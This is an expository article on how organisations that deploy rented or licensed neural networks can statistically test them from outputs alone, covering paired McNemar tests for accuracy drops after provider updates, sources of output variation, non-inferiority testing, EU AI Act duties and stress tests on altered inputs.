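# Black-box statistical testing of neural networks by the organisations that deploy them

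## What can a deployer learn about a model it cannot inspect?

Black-box statistical testing judges a neural network by its outputs alone. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit example data. Training one takes data, hardware and skills that most organisations do not have, so they buy or rent a finished model. For example, a hospital licenses software that reads chest X-rays, and an insurer pays per request for a language model that sorts its post into claims, complaints and everything else. The insurer has what engineers call black-box access, meaning it can send the model a letter and read the answer, but the supplier keeps the weights, code and training data.

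The provider is the company that built the model or serves it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work but did not build it. The European Union's AI Act uses both words in nearly the same sense. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority" outside private life.

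Providers normally test a model before they sell it, but they test it on their own data, and the results describe the model as it was at the time. A hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines, can change from one week to the next without notice to customers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented such shifts in ChatGPT over a few months of 2023. A model's behaviour can also change without retraining. In a draft standard on statistical robustness testing, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) warn that moving a network to other hardware, numerical precision or supporting software can affect how it copes with difficult inputs. The deployer's circumstances change too. The position paper *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that checking a model in use is a statistical problem because inputs shift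 over time, users change their habits, and correct answers arrive late or never.

### Three levels of black-box access

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by their level of access. A provider's internal teams have white-box access to the model's internals and the training pipeline. Trusted outside auditors get something in between, such as documentation and controlled access. External researchers and ordinary users have black-box access, which means they see only inputs and outputs. Most deployers also have only black-box access unless their contract gives them more. Black-box access comes in degrees, and what a deployer can learn depends a good deal on which degree it has.

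With the least access, a deployer sees only the model's output, such as the label "complaint" or a passage of text. If it already has the correct answers for some inputs, it can check whether the model was right on each and estimate accuracy, the probability that the output is correct on an input drawn from a stated population. It can also compare today's answers with last month's, but it cannot detect changes in the model that leave the answer the same. For example, if the probability the model assigns to "complaint" over "claim" falls from 95% to 55%, the label is still "complaint".

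Confidence scores can reveal changes in a model's behaviour. Many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 for each label. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log-probabilities. With these scores, a deployer can see from a single request how close the model was to giving another answer. Until the deployer has compared the scores with known answers, they are better evidence of change than of accuracy, because a score of 0.9 does not mean that the model is right nine times in ten.

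Repeated sampling is the third possibility. Language model services usually pick each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a deployer can estimate the probabilities by sending it many times and counting the answers. This is slow because a precise estimate takes many repeats. If the model gives a certain answer 70% of the time, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its chance error) after 20 repeats is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 2,100 repeats, whereas a log-probability would give the probability of a one-token answer in a single request. However, counting works on whole answers as well as single tokens, and it needs only the text from the provider. It also keeps the deployer from mistaking chance variation for a change in the model. Repeats add nothing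 for a classifier that always returns the same label for the same input.

### Four questions that look like one

Suppose the insurer finds that its model sorted 93% of letters correctly in January and 87% in June. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse. The insurer could be asking any of four questions, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | What stays fixed | What the deployer compares | Correct answers needed? |
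| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has accuracy fallen on fixed inputs? | The test items | Share correct, then and now | Yes |
| Have the inputs changed? | The way of collecting inputs | Old inputs with new ones | No |
| Has the provider changed the model? | The test items | Outputs, then and now | No |
| Does accuracy survive altered inputs? | The model | Share correct on originals and on altered copies | Usually |

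A change in the inputs can by itself lower a model's measured accuracy from 93% to 87%. Suppose the model is right on 95% of typed letters and 75% of handwritten ones. In January one letter in ten was handwritten, so its overall accuracy was 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. By June four in ten were handwritten, and overall accuracy was 87%, although the model's accuracy on each kind of letter had not changed. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or labels met in use and those in the test data. The ISO/IEC draft gives a similar example, in which a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women is used with a population that is 80% male, and its measured performance changes.

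The opposite also happens. The insurer keeps 1,000 old letters with known answers and runs them again after a suspected update. The model gets 930 right, as before. Yet 40 letters that it used to sort correctly now go wrong, and 40 that it used to get wrong now come out right. Each of these 80 is a flip, an item scored correct in one run and wrong in the other. Accuracy has not moved at all, but 80 customers' letters land on a different desk. A comparison of outputs would pick this up and a comparison of accuracy would not. (If the model answers partly at random, some flips would occur with no update, so the count alone settles little.)

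Testing a model on altered inputs can reveal failures even when nothing has changed. A model may have failed on crooked scans since the day the insurer bought it, and tests on the old letters would not reveal this if all of them were scanned straight.

The questions also call for different remedies. The insurer can respond to an unwanted update by complaining to the provider or asking for the old version back, but neither would help if the model's inputs contained more handwriting than before.

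### How a hypothesis test works

All these comparisons rest on samples, which vary by chance. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when a result is too extreme to attribute to chance. Testing whether a coin is fair is the easiest example to follow.

Someone who suspects that a coin favours heads tosses it 100 times and gets 60 heads. The null hypothesis, the claim she is trying to reject, is that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 2.8%, the chance that a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. If the coin came straight from the mint, it is still very probably an ordinary coin, even after 60 heads.

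She should choose a decision rule before the first toss. Suppose she accepts a false alarm rate, written α, of at most 5%, meaning she will call a fair coin unfair no more than one time in twenty. For 100 tosses, the rule is then to call the coin unfair if it lands heads 59 times or more, which a fair coin does about 4.4% of the time. With 60 heads, she rejects the null hypothesis.

Power is the probability that the test detects a fault of a given size when the fault is there. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, her rule detects the bias in about 62% of attempts. If it lands heads 55% of the time, the rule detects the bias in only about 24%, so "no significant difference" after 100 tosses is weak evidence that the coin is fair. With 1,000 tosses and the threshold moved to 527 heads, the false alarm rate is still under 5% and power against the 55% coin rises to about 93%.

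A confidence interval gives more information than a verdict of "significant". It is a range computed from the data by a method that, over many repetitions, covers the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, it runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so the coin may be almost fair or badly biased. The interval just reaches 50%, although the test rejected fairness, because the interval allows for error in both directions while the test checked only for too many heads.

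For the insurer, each letter corresponds to a coin toss and a correct answer to heads, provided that the letters are independent draws from the population it cares about. Unlike the suspicious gambler, the deployer also needs a tolerance, the largest loss of accuracy or change of behaviour that it will accept, because a large enough sample exposes differences too small to matter. For example, 100,000 tosses would usually reveal a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time. The deployer must set the tolerance, like the threshold, before testing begins.

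### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Robustness is the degree to which accuracy holds when inputs are altered, so the term means little unless the alterations are specified. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness "of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from robustness "to what", the disturbances the system must withstand. It treats natural disturbances, such as noise or a new patient population, separately from deliberate manipulation.

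For testing, the most important difference between average-case and worst-case robustness is how the alteration is chosen. To measure average-case robustness, the deployer draws inputs x from its population, draws alterations δ (such as typos, blur or background noise) at random from a stated distribution, and records how often the model is correct on the altered input x + δ. Worst-case robustness assumes that an attacker will choose whichever alteration causes an error, so an input counts as a success only if the model is correct for every alteration in a stated set.

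The two figures can be almost 100 percentage points apart. If each letter has 1,000 possible one-character typos and exactly one of them makes the model err, the model is right 99.9% of the time under random typos but 0% of the time against an attacker who can find the bad typo. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's term "robustness" to unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" to deliberate ones. This distinction corresponds only loosely to the one between average and worst cases, because an ordinary user can make the worst typo by accident.

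### European duties and the missing standards

The AI Act's testing duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists uses such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, along with safety components of regulated products. The high-risk class may well include the hospital's X-ray reader but probably not the insurer's letter sorter.

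Article 15 requires providers of these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The attacks to address under the cybersecurity duty include adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data, according to the text from Osborne Clarke. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. Article 26 prescribes no statistical test, but a deployer that measures nothing will seldom have reason to suspect a risk before harm occurs.

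The law does not treat every update as a "substantial modification". The term covers only changes that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affect compliance or the intended purpose. An update that the provider planned from the start is therefore excluded, even if it changes many of the model's outputs.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to Mondaq, the rules will cover systems already in service before those dates only if their design changes significantly.

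One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn "appropriate level" into something a company can check. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026 one standard had been published, on quality management, and those on accuracy and robustness were still in preparation. A non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, written before the Omnibus was approved, already lists a joint draft covering both. DIN, the German standards institute, now has a separate project for each. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, and DIN gives the same date for the accuracy project. CEN-CENELEC's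 draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, has been open for comment since May 2026 and is due in January 2027. To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft to skip the final vote after a favourable consultation, with the comments left for the next edition.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the forthcoming standards will settle much, because Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds and the standards are meant to cover every sector at once. They compare two medical systems that classify images with the same broad type of network. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis researchers assessed robustness by training their system on chest X-rays from Shenzhen and testing it on American ones. Both teams could say they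 had assessed robustness, but a hospital could learn nothing from either result about the danger the other team tested. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act does not even define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle".

The criticism is fair, though a single numerical threshold for both X-rays and letter sorting would be worse than none. A standard can reasonably fix the procedure instead, and the ISO/IEC draft, which came out a few weeks after the paper by Tamponi and colleagues, partly does this. It requires the organisation to name the disturbances it expects, and to choose and justify a threshold for each. The organisation must also regularly collect data representative of actual use and check the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

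## Has accuracy dropped on a labelled test set?

Suppose the insurer runs 2,000 old letters with known answers through its model before and after a suspected update. The model sorts 1,800 of them correctly the first time (90%) and 1,780 the second time (89%). The insurer wants to know whether the model has become worse at sorting letters in general or whether the one-point drop could easily be due to chance.

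Both runs used the same letters, so the second set cannot have been harder than the first by bad luck. Treating the two accuracies like separate opinion polls wrongly allows for that possibility. Under that treatment, the standard error of the first accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or 0.67 percentage points, and that of the second is 0.70 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.67² + 0.70²), or 0.97 points. The drop is barely larger than that, and a one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.15, so an insurer relying on this test would probably do nothing.

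### Counting the flips

A paired test takes advantage of this by comparing the two runs letter by letter. Each letter falls into one of four cells.

| | Correct after the update | Wrong after the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct before** | d = 1,740 | b = 60 |
| **Wrong before** | c = 40 | a = 160 |

With N letters in total, accuracy was (b + d)/N before the update and (c + d)/N after it. It therefore dropped by (b − c)/N, which is 20/2,000, or one percentage point. The 1,740 letters that the model sorted correctly both times cancel out, and the 160 that it got wrong both times are in neither numerator. Whether accuracy has changed therefore depends only on the 100 flips.

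The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this observation in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, a paper from Amazon presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adapt it to language models in an exact, one-sided form. If accuracy has not changed, an item is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Each flip is then like the toss of a fair coin, with "got worse" for heads. Given b + c flips, the number that got worse follows a binomial distribution:

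b ~ Binomial(b + c, 1/2)

The p-value is the probability of b or more heads in b + c tosses. For the insurer, this is the probability of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses, about 0.028, as in the earlier coin example. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the insurer can reject the claim that accuracy has not fallen.

The two accuracies alone would not have been enough to decide this. A drop from 90% to 89% could also come from 20 letters getting worse and none improving, which would give a p-value of about one in a million, or from 210 getting worse and 190 improving, which would give about 0.17.

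The test is one-sided because the insurer is looking only for a drop in accuracy. If it also wanted to detect improvements, the p-value would double to 0.057. The insurer must choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before it sees the results. The 5% rate applies only to a single planned comparison of independent, correctly labelled letters, and an insurer that repeats the test every week will eventually get a false alarm.

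The exact test is overcautious when few items flip. If only four items flip, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, when all four get worse, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the true false alarm rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate averaged only 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its rate averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%, although no theorem guarantees that it will stay below that level in other scenarios. For the insurer, it gives a p-value of 0.023 instead of 0.028. The mid-p version is the better choice for a hospital with 80 labelled X-rays, but with hundreds of flips the two versions hardly differ.

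### How many items the test needs

Power depends on the size of the drop, the number of items, N, and the share of items that flip. Each item scores +1 if its answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 if it stayed the same. If accuracy has not changed, the variance of this score equals the flip probability, p_flip, so the standard error of the measured drop is √(p_flip/N). In the example it is √(0.05/2,000), or 0.5 percentage points, about half the figure from the opinion-poll method.

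In large samples, the test rejects when the measured drop exceeds t_α standard errors, where t_α is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%. If the true drop is δ, the power is approximately

1 − Φ(t_α − δ√(N/p_flip))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 2,000 letters, 5% flips and a true drop of one point, this gives 64%, so an insurer with a test set of this size would miss such a drop about one time in three.

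Solving the formula for N, the test set size, gives (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_flip/δ² for 80% power. This is about 3,090 items for a one-point drop with 5% flips. Without pairing, the insurer would need about 11,600 items in each run. The table gives the number of items for other cases, again with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate.

| True drop | 3% of items flip | 5% flip | 10% flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
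| 2 points | 460 | 770 | 1,550 |
| 1 point | 1,850 | 3,090 | 6,180 |
| 0.5 points | 7,420 | 12,370 | 24,730 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items. The test uses only flips, but more flips make a drop of a given size harder to detect, because 20 extra losses stand out among 100 flips but not among 400.

Before the update, the deployer has to guess the flip rate. Running the current model twice and counting the flips gives a lower limit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study of more than 100,000 pairs of language models, provides a rule of thumb for a higher guess. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference between two models was close to A(1 − A), where A is the accuracy of one of them. At 90% accuracy, that means about 9% flips, and the deployer would need about 5,560 letters to detect a one-point drop. These figures are suitable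 when a provider has replaced one model with another, but they are probably too high for a small adjustment to the same model.

### Why scores change when the model has not

Some flips occur even when the provider has changed nothing. One cause is the random choice of tokens described earlier. Many services have a setting called temperature that controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. Some providers have withdrawn the setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models.

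Even at temperature zero, outputs can vary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.008. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most of these models split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the hardware and on the batch, the group of requests handled together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver and library updates among the causes.

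A customer of a hosted model cannot control the batch. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that nearly all language model services give varying outputs mainly because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies. The model's output for the insurer's letter can therefore differ between a busy hour and the night.

Rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by a hundredth of a point in another. Once the model has written a different word, the rest of the answer can differ too. They ran four small open models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four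 GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) had a standard deviation of 9 points across the configurations. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. The variation nearly vanished when the researchers used 32-bit numbers, but customers can seldom request this.

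This variation does not produce extra false alarms in the paired test. Suppose the model sorts a particular letter correctly with probability r each time, both before and after the update. It goes from right to wrong with probability r(1 − r) and from wrong to right with the same probability, (1 − r)r. Random variation therefore adds equally to b and c on average. It does reduce the test's power, because it raises the flip rate.

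The insurer can still bias the test through its choice of letters. If it builds its test set from letters that the model sorted correctly in the saved run, every answer that changes will go from right to wrong, and even an unchanged model will seem to have got worse. It should choose the letters without looking at the results of that run.

### Averaging several runs

A deployer can reduce the noise by running each item several times and averaging the scores. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, from data noise, which arises from the choice of questions sampled for the test. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, but this was the larger of the two in most of Wang's comparisons between models, so averaging helped a good deal.

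Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. In an unpaired comparison, two such models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. The gain depends on how random the model is. On another programming benchmark, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

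However, treating repeats as new items makes weak evidence look overwhelming. If the insurer ran its 2,000 letters ten times and got identical results each time, it might enter b = 600 and c = 400 into the test. The p-value would fall from 0.028 to about one in seven billion, although the insurer would have learned nothing from the repeats.

Kübler and colleagues instead average the scores for each item and use a permutation test. The deployer subtracts each item's average after the update from its average before, then takes the mean of these differences. If the update made no difference, each item's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The deployer therefore reverses the signs at random many times, say 100,000, and counts how often the mean is at least as large as the real one. If this happens k times in m attempts, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). The same method works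 for scores other than right and wrong, such as marks out of ten for a summary.

### A trial on compressed models

Providers can make a model cheaper to run by storing some of its numbers with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. Kübler and colleagues examined whether the paired test could detect any resulting loss of accuracy. They ran several open models, including Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.3 70B (with 8 and 70 billion weights), each in its original 16-bit form and in compressed forms. The six public benchmarks they used had 25,282 items in total and covered reasoning, science, mathematics, professional knowledge and instruction following. They excluded the mathematics benchmark for the 70B model because of a scoring problem, leaving 20,282 items.

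They also reran the 8B model in four ways that should not affect accuracy: with the same command, with different serving software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. The table shows two of these checks and four compressed versions, with accuracy gains listed as negative drops.

| Model and change | Got worse (b) | Improved (c) | Drop in points | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
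| 8B, same command again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, older GPU | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point version | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 70B, 8-bit integer version | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 0.000013 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The test flagged none of the four harmless changes, which each flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of items. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were in the mathematics benchmark, probably because small differences can grow more over long worked solutions.

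The paired test's clearest success was detecting a 0.79-point drop in the 8B model's accuracy. The model kept its original weights and used 8-bit numbers only in the attention calculation, which relates each token to those before it, and in the cache that stores that calculation's intermediate results. A rule that ignored any drop under two points would have missed this. An unpaired test on the same accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.04, some two thousand times larger than the paired test's.

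Counting flips without regard to direction would have misled the deployer. The 8-bit floating-point version flipped 8.7% of items and the version with the 8-bit cache flipped 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work by Abhinav Dutta and colleagues, who proposed the flip rate as a sign of damage. The criticism is right about accuracy, though a deployer may have other reasons to care that 2,200 answers have changed.

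The 0.29-point drop in the 70B model is much weaker evidence. The paper's abstract claims that the tests can "confidently" attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation, but a p-value of 0.025 does not justify much confidence when the researchers tested 13 compressed versions. Even if none of them had lost accuracy, one p-value this low would not be surprising. The 0.61-point drop in the same model is a better guide to the size of drop the method can detect with 20,000 items.

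A significant result does not identify the cause of a drop. Accuracy fell from 57% to 18% in a 4-bit version of the 70B model. The loss was far smaller when the researchers ran the same compressed model in different serving software, so they suspect a bug in the first program. A customer who saw only the outputs could not have told whether compression or a bug caused the drop.

### Combining several test sets

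A deployer often has several test sets, such as one for each language or type of letter. If it tests each separately at the 5% level and reacts to any rejection, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of sets. With six independent sets and no real change, it can reach 26%. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the sets into a single test.

The pooled test adds up b and c across all sets and applies the McNemar test to the totals. It works best when the update has lowered accuracy slightly on every set. However, a large set with no change in accuracy can mask a drop on a small one, and gains on one set can offset losses on another.

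The max drop test checks for damage in a single set. For each set, it calculates how many standard errors the share of flips that got worse lies above one half, then takes the largest value. A computer then repeatedly simulates fair coin tosses for all the sets to find how often chance alone produces a maximum that large, which accounts for the number of sets.

Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each of the T sets and combines them into the statistic −2 Σ ln(p). If accuracy has not dropped on any set, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. It can be large because one p-value is very small or because several are fairly small. In simulations with up to 20 sets, the method's power was between those of the other two methods.

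The tests can give different results, as they did for a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights. Its accuracy fell by only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of 1,192 difficult science questions, 17 answers got worse and only 4 improved. The max drop test gave a p-value of 0.014, and Fisher's method gave 0.013.

Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests rejects at 5%. They note that this guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 15%, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower. To guarantee at most 5%, a deployer can flag the model only when at least one test gives a p-value below 1.67%. The GPQA result would still be flagged, but the 0.29-point drop in the 70B model would not, since its smallest p-value was 2.5%. It is simpler to choose one test in advance, based on the damage the deployer fears most.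 The insurer would choose the pooled test if it most feared a general loss of quality, or max drop if it most feared a failure confined to handwritten French letters.

### Leaving out items that never flip

Because only flips count, a deployer can save money by leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. Removing an item that gives the same result in both runs changes neither b nor c, so the p-value stays the same. Such items are hard to identify in advance. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Removing such questions almost halved the set but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

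Removing easy questions from the test set works well for lightly altered versions of one model, which tend to fail on questions that were already borderline. If the provider swaps in a different model, though, the new model could fail on the easy questions that were removed, so the insurer should keep a random sample of the easy letters. The shortened set also no longer measures accuracy on ordinary letters, and a drop on it will look larger than the drop in actual use.

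### Showing that accuracy has held

As in the coin example, a p-value above 5% does not show that nothing is wrong. With only 200 letters and 5% flips, the test would miss a one-point drop about 84% of the time. Because smaller tests miss more drops, a deployer that took every non-significant result as good news could make that result more likely by testing fewer letters.

The mistake of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence is common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a methods paper on comparing hospitals, cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. Of these reports, 67% based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin fixed in advance.

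The remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis. The deployer sets a tolerance and assumes that accuracy has fallen by at least that much until the data show otherwise. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a stroke study with the same structure as the insurer's problem. Each patient had one ward round by video and one in person on the same day, and the researchers wanted to show that assessments by video were correct nearly as often as those in person.

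The easiest way to run the test is to calculate an upper bound on the drop. For the insurer, the measured drop is 1 point and its standard error is √((0.05 − 0.01²)/2,000), or 0.5 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 0.5, or about 1.8 points. The insurer can conclude that the loss is acceptable if it set its tolerance at 2 points before testing, but not if it set it at 1.5. Together with the earlier result, this gives the insurer good evidence that accuracy fell, but by less than 2 points.

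Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a more careful version of this calculation. Nam's test estimates the standard error by assuming that the true drop equals the tolerance, and at a tolerance of zero it becomes McNemar's test. Tango's confidence interval uses the same principle and gives the insurer an upper bound of 1.84 points instead of 1.82. The difference matters more when there are few flips.

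With the ordinary test, the deployer keeps using the updated model unless there is evidence that accuracy has dropped, while with the tolerance test, it accepts the update only if there is evidence that any drop is small. If the evidence is inconclusive, the deployer therefore keeps the update under the ordinary test and rejects it under the tolerance test. The tolerance test is better for the hospital's X-ray reader, because missing a drop in accuracy could harm patients.

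It can also require more data. If accuracy has not changed and 5% of items flip, the hospital needs about 3,090 X-rays for an 80% chance of showing that any drop is under one percentage point. If accuracy has fallen by half a point, which is within the tolerance, it needs about 12,370.

### What the deployer must have saved

A deployer can run the paired tests only if it kept the earlier version's result for every item. If the insurer had recorded just "90% correct", it could work out after the update that b − c = 20, but not that b + c = 100, and would be left with the unpaired p-value of 0.15. It could not count on running the old version again, because the provider might have withdrawn it.

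The insurer should therefore run the test set while the current version is still available. For each letter it should store the exact input, including any instructions and settings, the model's full output, the correct answer, the date and the provider's version name. It needs the full output as well as the score to mark both runs by the same rules. Otherwise a correction to the marking program could look like a change in the model. A second run of the current version shows how many flips occur without an update.

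The insurer also needs a rule for requests that fail. Hengelbrock and colleagues warn that analysing only complete pairs gives a biased answer when missing results are related to the outcome. Suppose the updated model times out on long letters, which the previous version sorted correctly. Dropping those letters from the comparison would hide the drop in accuracy. Since an unsorted letter is no use to the insurer, the insurer should count a timeout in either run as an error in that run.

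## Does accuracy hold when inputs are noisy or altered?

The insurer's 2,000 test letters are clean scans, but some of the letters it receives are crooked, faint or full of typos. A stress test measures how much accuracy the model loses on such inputs. The deployer alters the test letters and runs the same model on both versions. Each altered letter is paired with its original, so the paired comparison used in the last section to test a change of model also works here.

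### How to run a stress test

The deployer first lists the alterations that occur in use, as the ISO/IEC draft standard requires. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tests traffic-sign recognition networks against alterations drawn from road conditions, including camera noise, changes of angle, position and light, and stickers on the signs. The insurer could compile its own list from a few hundred recent letters. Each alteration must leave the correct answer unchanged. Adding three typos to a complaint meets this condition, but deleting the word "not" may turn the complaint into something else.

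Next, the deployer fixes the severity levels, such as degrees of rotation or typos per sentence. The most severe level should still be legible to a person, since misreading an illegible letter is hardly a fault in the model. Software can't fully determine legibility. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) found that people could identify some images but not others with the same automatic quality score. Somebody at the insurer should therefore look at a sample from each level.

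The deployer then runs the network on the clean and altered versions of the same items and counts the flips. Some loss of accuracy is likely, so testing whether the loss is within a tolerance is more useful than testing whether there is any. Suppose the insurer sets a tolerance of 2 points and rotates its letters by three different angles.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Got worse | Improved | Drop in points | 95% upper bound on the drop |
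| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | – | – | – | – |
| 2° | 89.6% | 28 | 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5° | 87.6% | 78 | 30 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 10° | 78.0% | 270 | 30 | 12.0 | 13.4 |

The model passes at 2° and fails at 5°. If the insurer tests the levels from mildest to most severe and stops at the first failure, its chance of wrongly passing at least one level is at most 5%, however many levels it planned to test.

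Finally, the deployer plots accuracy against severity. In this example, accuracy falls slowly up to 5° and quickly after that. The insurer can combine the curve with a count of how many of its letters are crooked and by how much. If 15% are off by 2°, 4% by 5° and 1% by 10°, the average loss of accuracy is 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 2.4 + 0.01 × 12, or about 0.3 points. The worst 1% of scans account for over 40% of that loss, so straightening them before sending them to the model would be worthwhile.

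Some alterations have a random part, such as the position of a typo, which the insurer can pick at random for each letter. If it makes several altered copies of a letter, it should average their scores first, as it would for repeated runs.

A published robustness score may describe the worst case instead of the average. Berghoff and colleagues counted a sign as a failure if they found any alteration within the stated range that made the network err, and they left out signs that the network misread before any alteration. They found that accuracy on unaltered signs is a poor guide to robustness. One of their two networks read 99.0% of the unaltered signs correctly and the other 97.4%. When they allowed a small change to every pixel, about half the signs passed with the less accurate network and almost none with the more accurate one.

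### Comparing robustness curves

Some models return a number, such as the expected cost of a claim, so the deployer measures the size of their errors instead of counting right answers. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. They add random noise to the numerical inputs and calculate the error on the whole test set. They repeat this many times with fresh noise and take the value that the error stays below 95% of the time as an upper bound for that amount of noise. The noise level σ is relative to how much each input normally varies between cases, so σ = 0.1 means noise a tenth as large as that variation.

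Dividing the bound by the error on clean inputs and plotting it against σ gives what they call a robustness curve. Levene and Harris fit it with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

y = L + (U − L) exp(−exp(−r(σ − m)))

L and U are the lower and upper limits of the curve, r controls how steeply it rises, and m is the noise level at which it rises fastest. They tried this on five small networks. For classifiers they used the Brier score, a squared error calculated from the confidence scores. The table gives the results with noise on all numerical inputs, and their proposed index for ranking the curves, on which 1 is the most robust.

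| Model's task | Noise level at which the error bound doubles | Robustness index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer death rates | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
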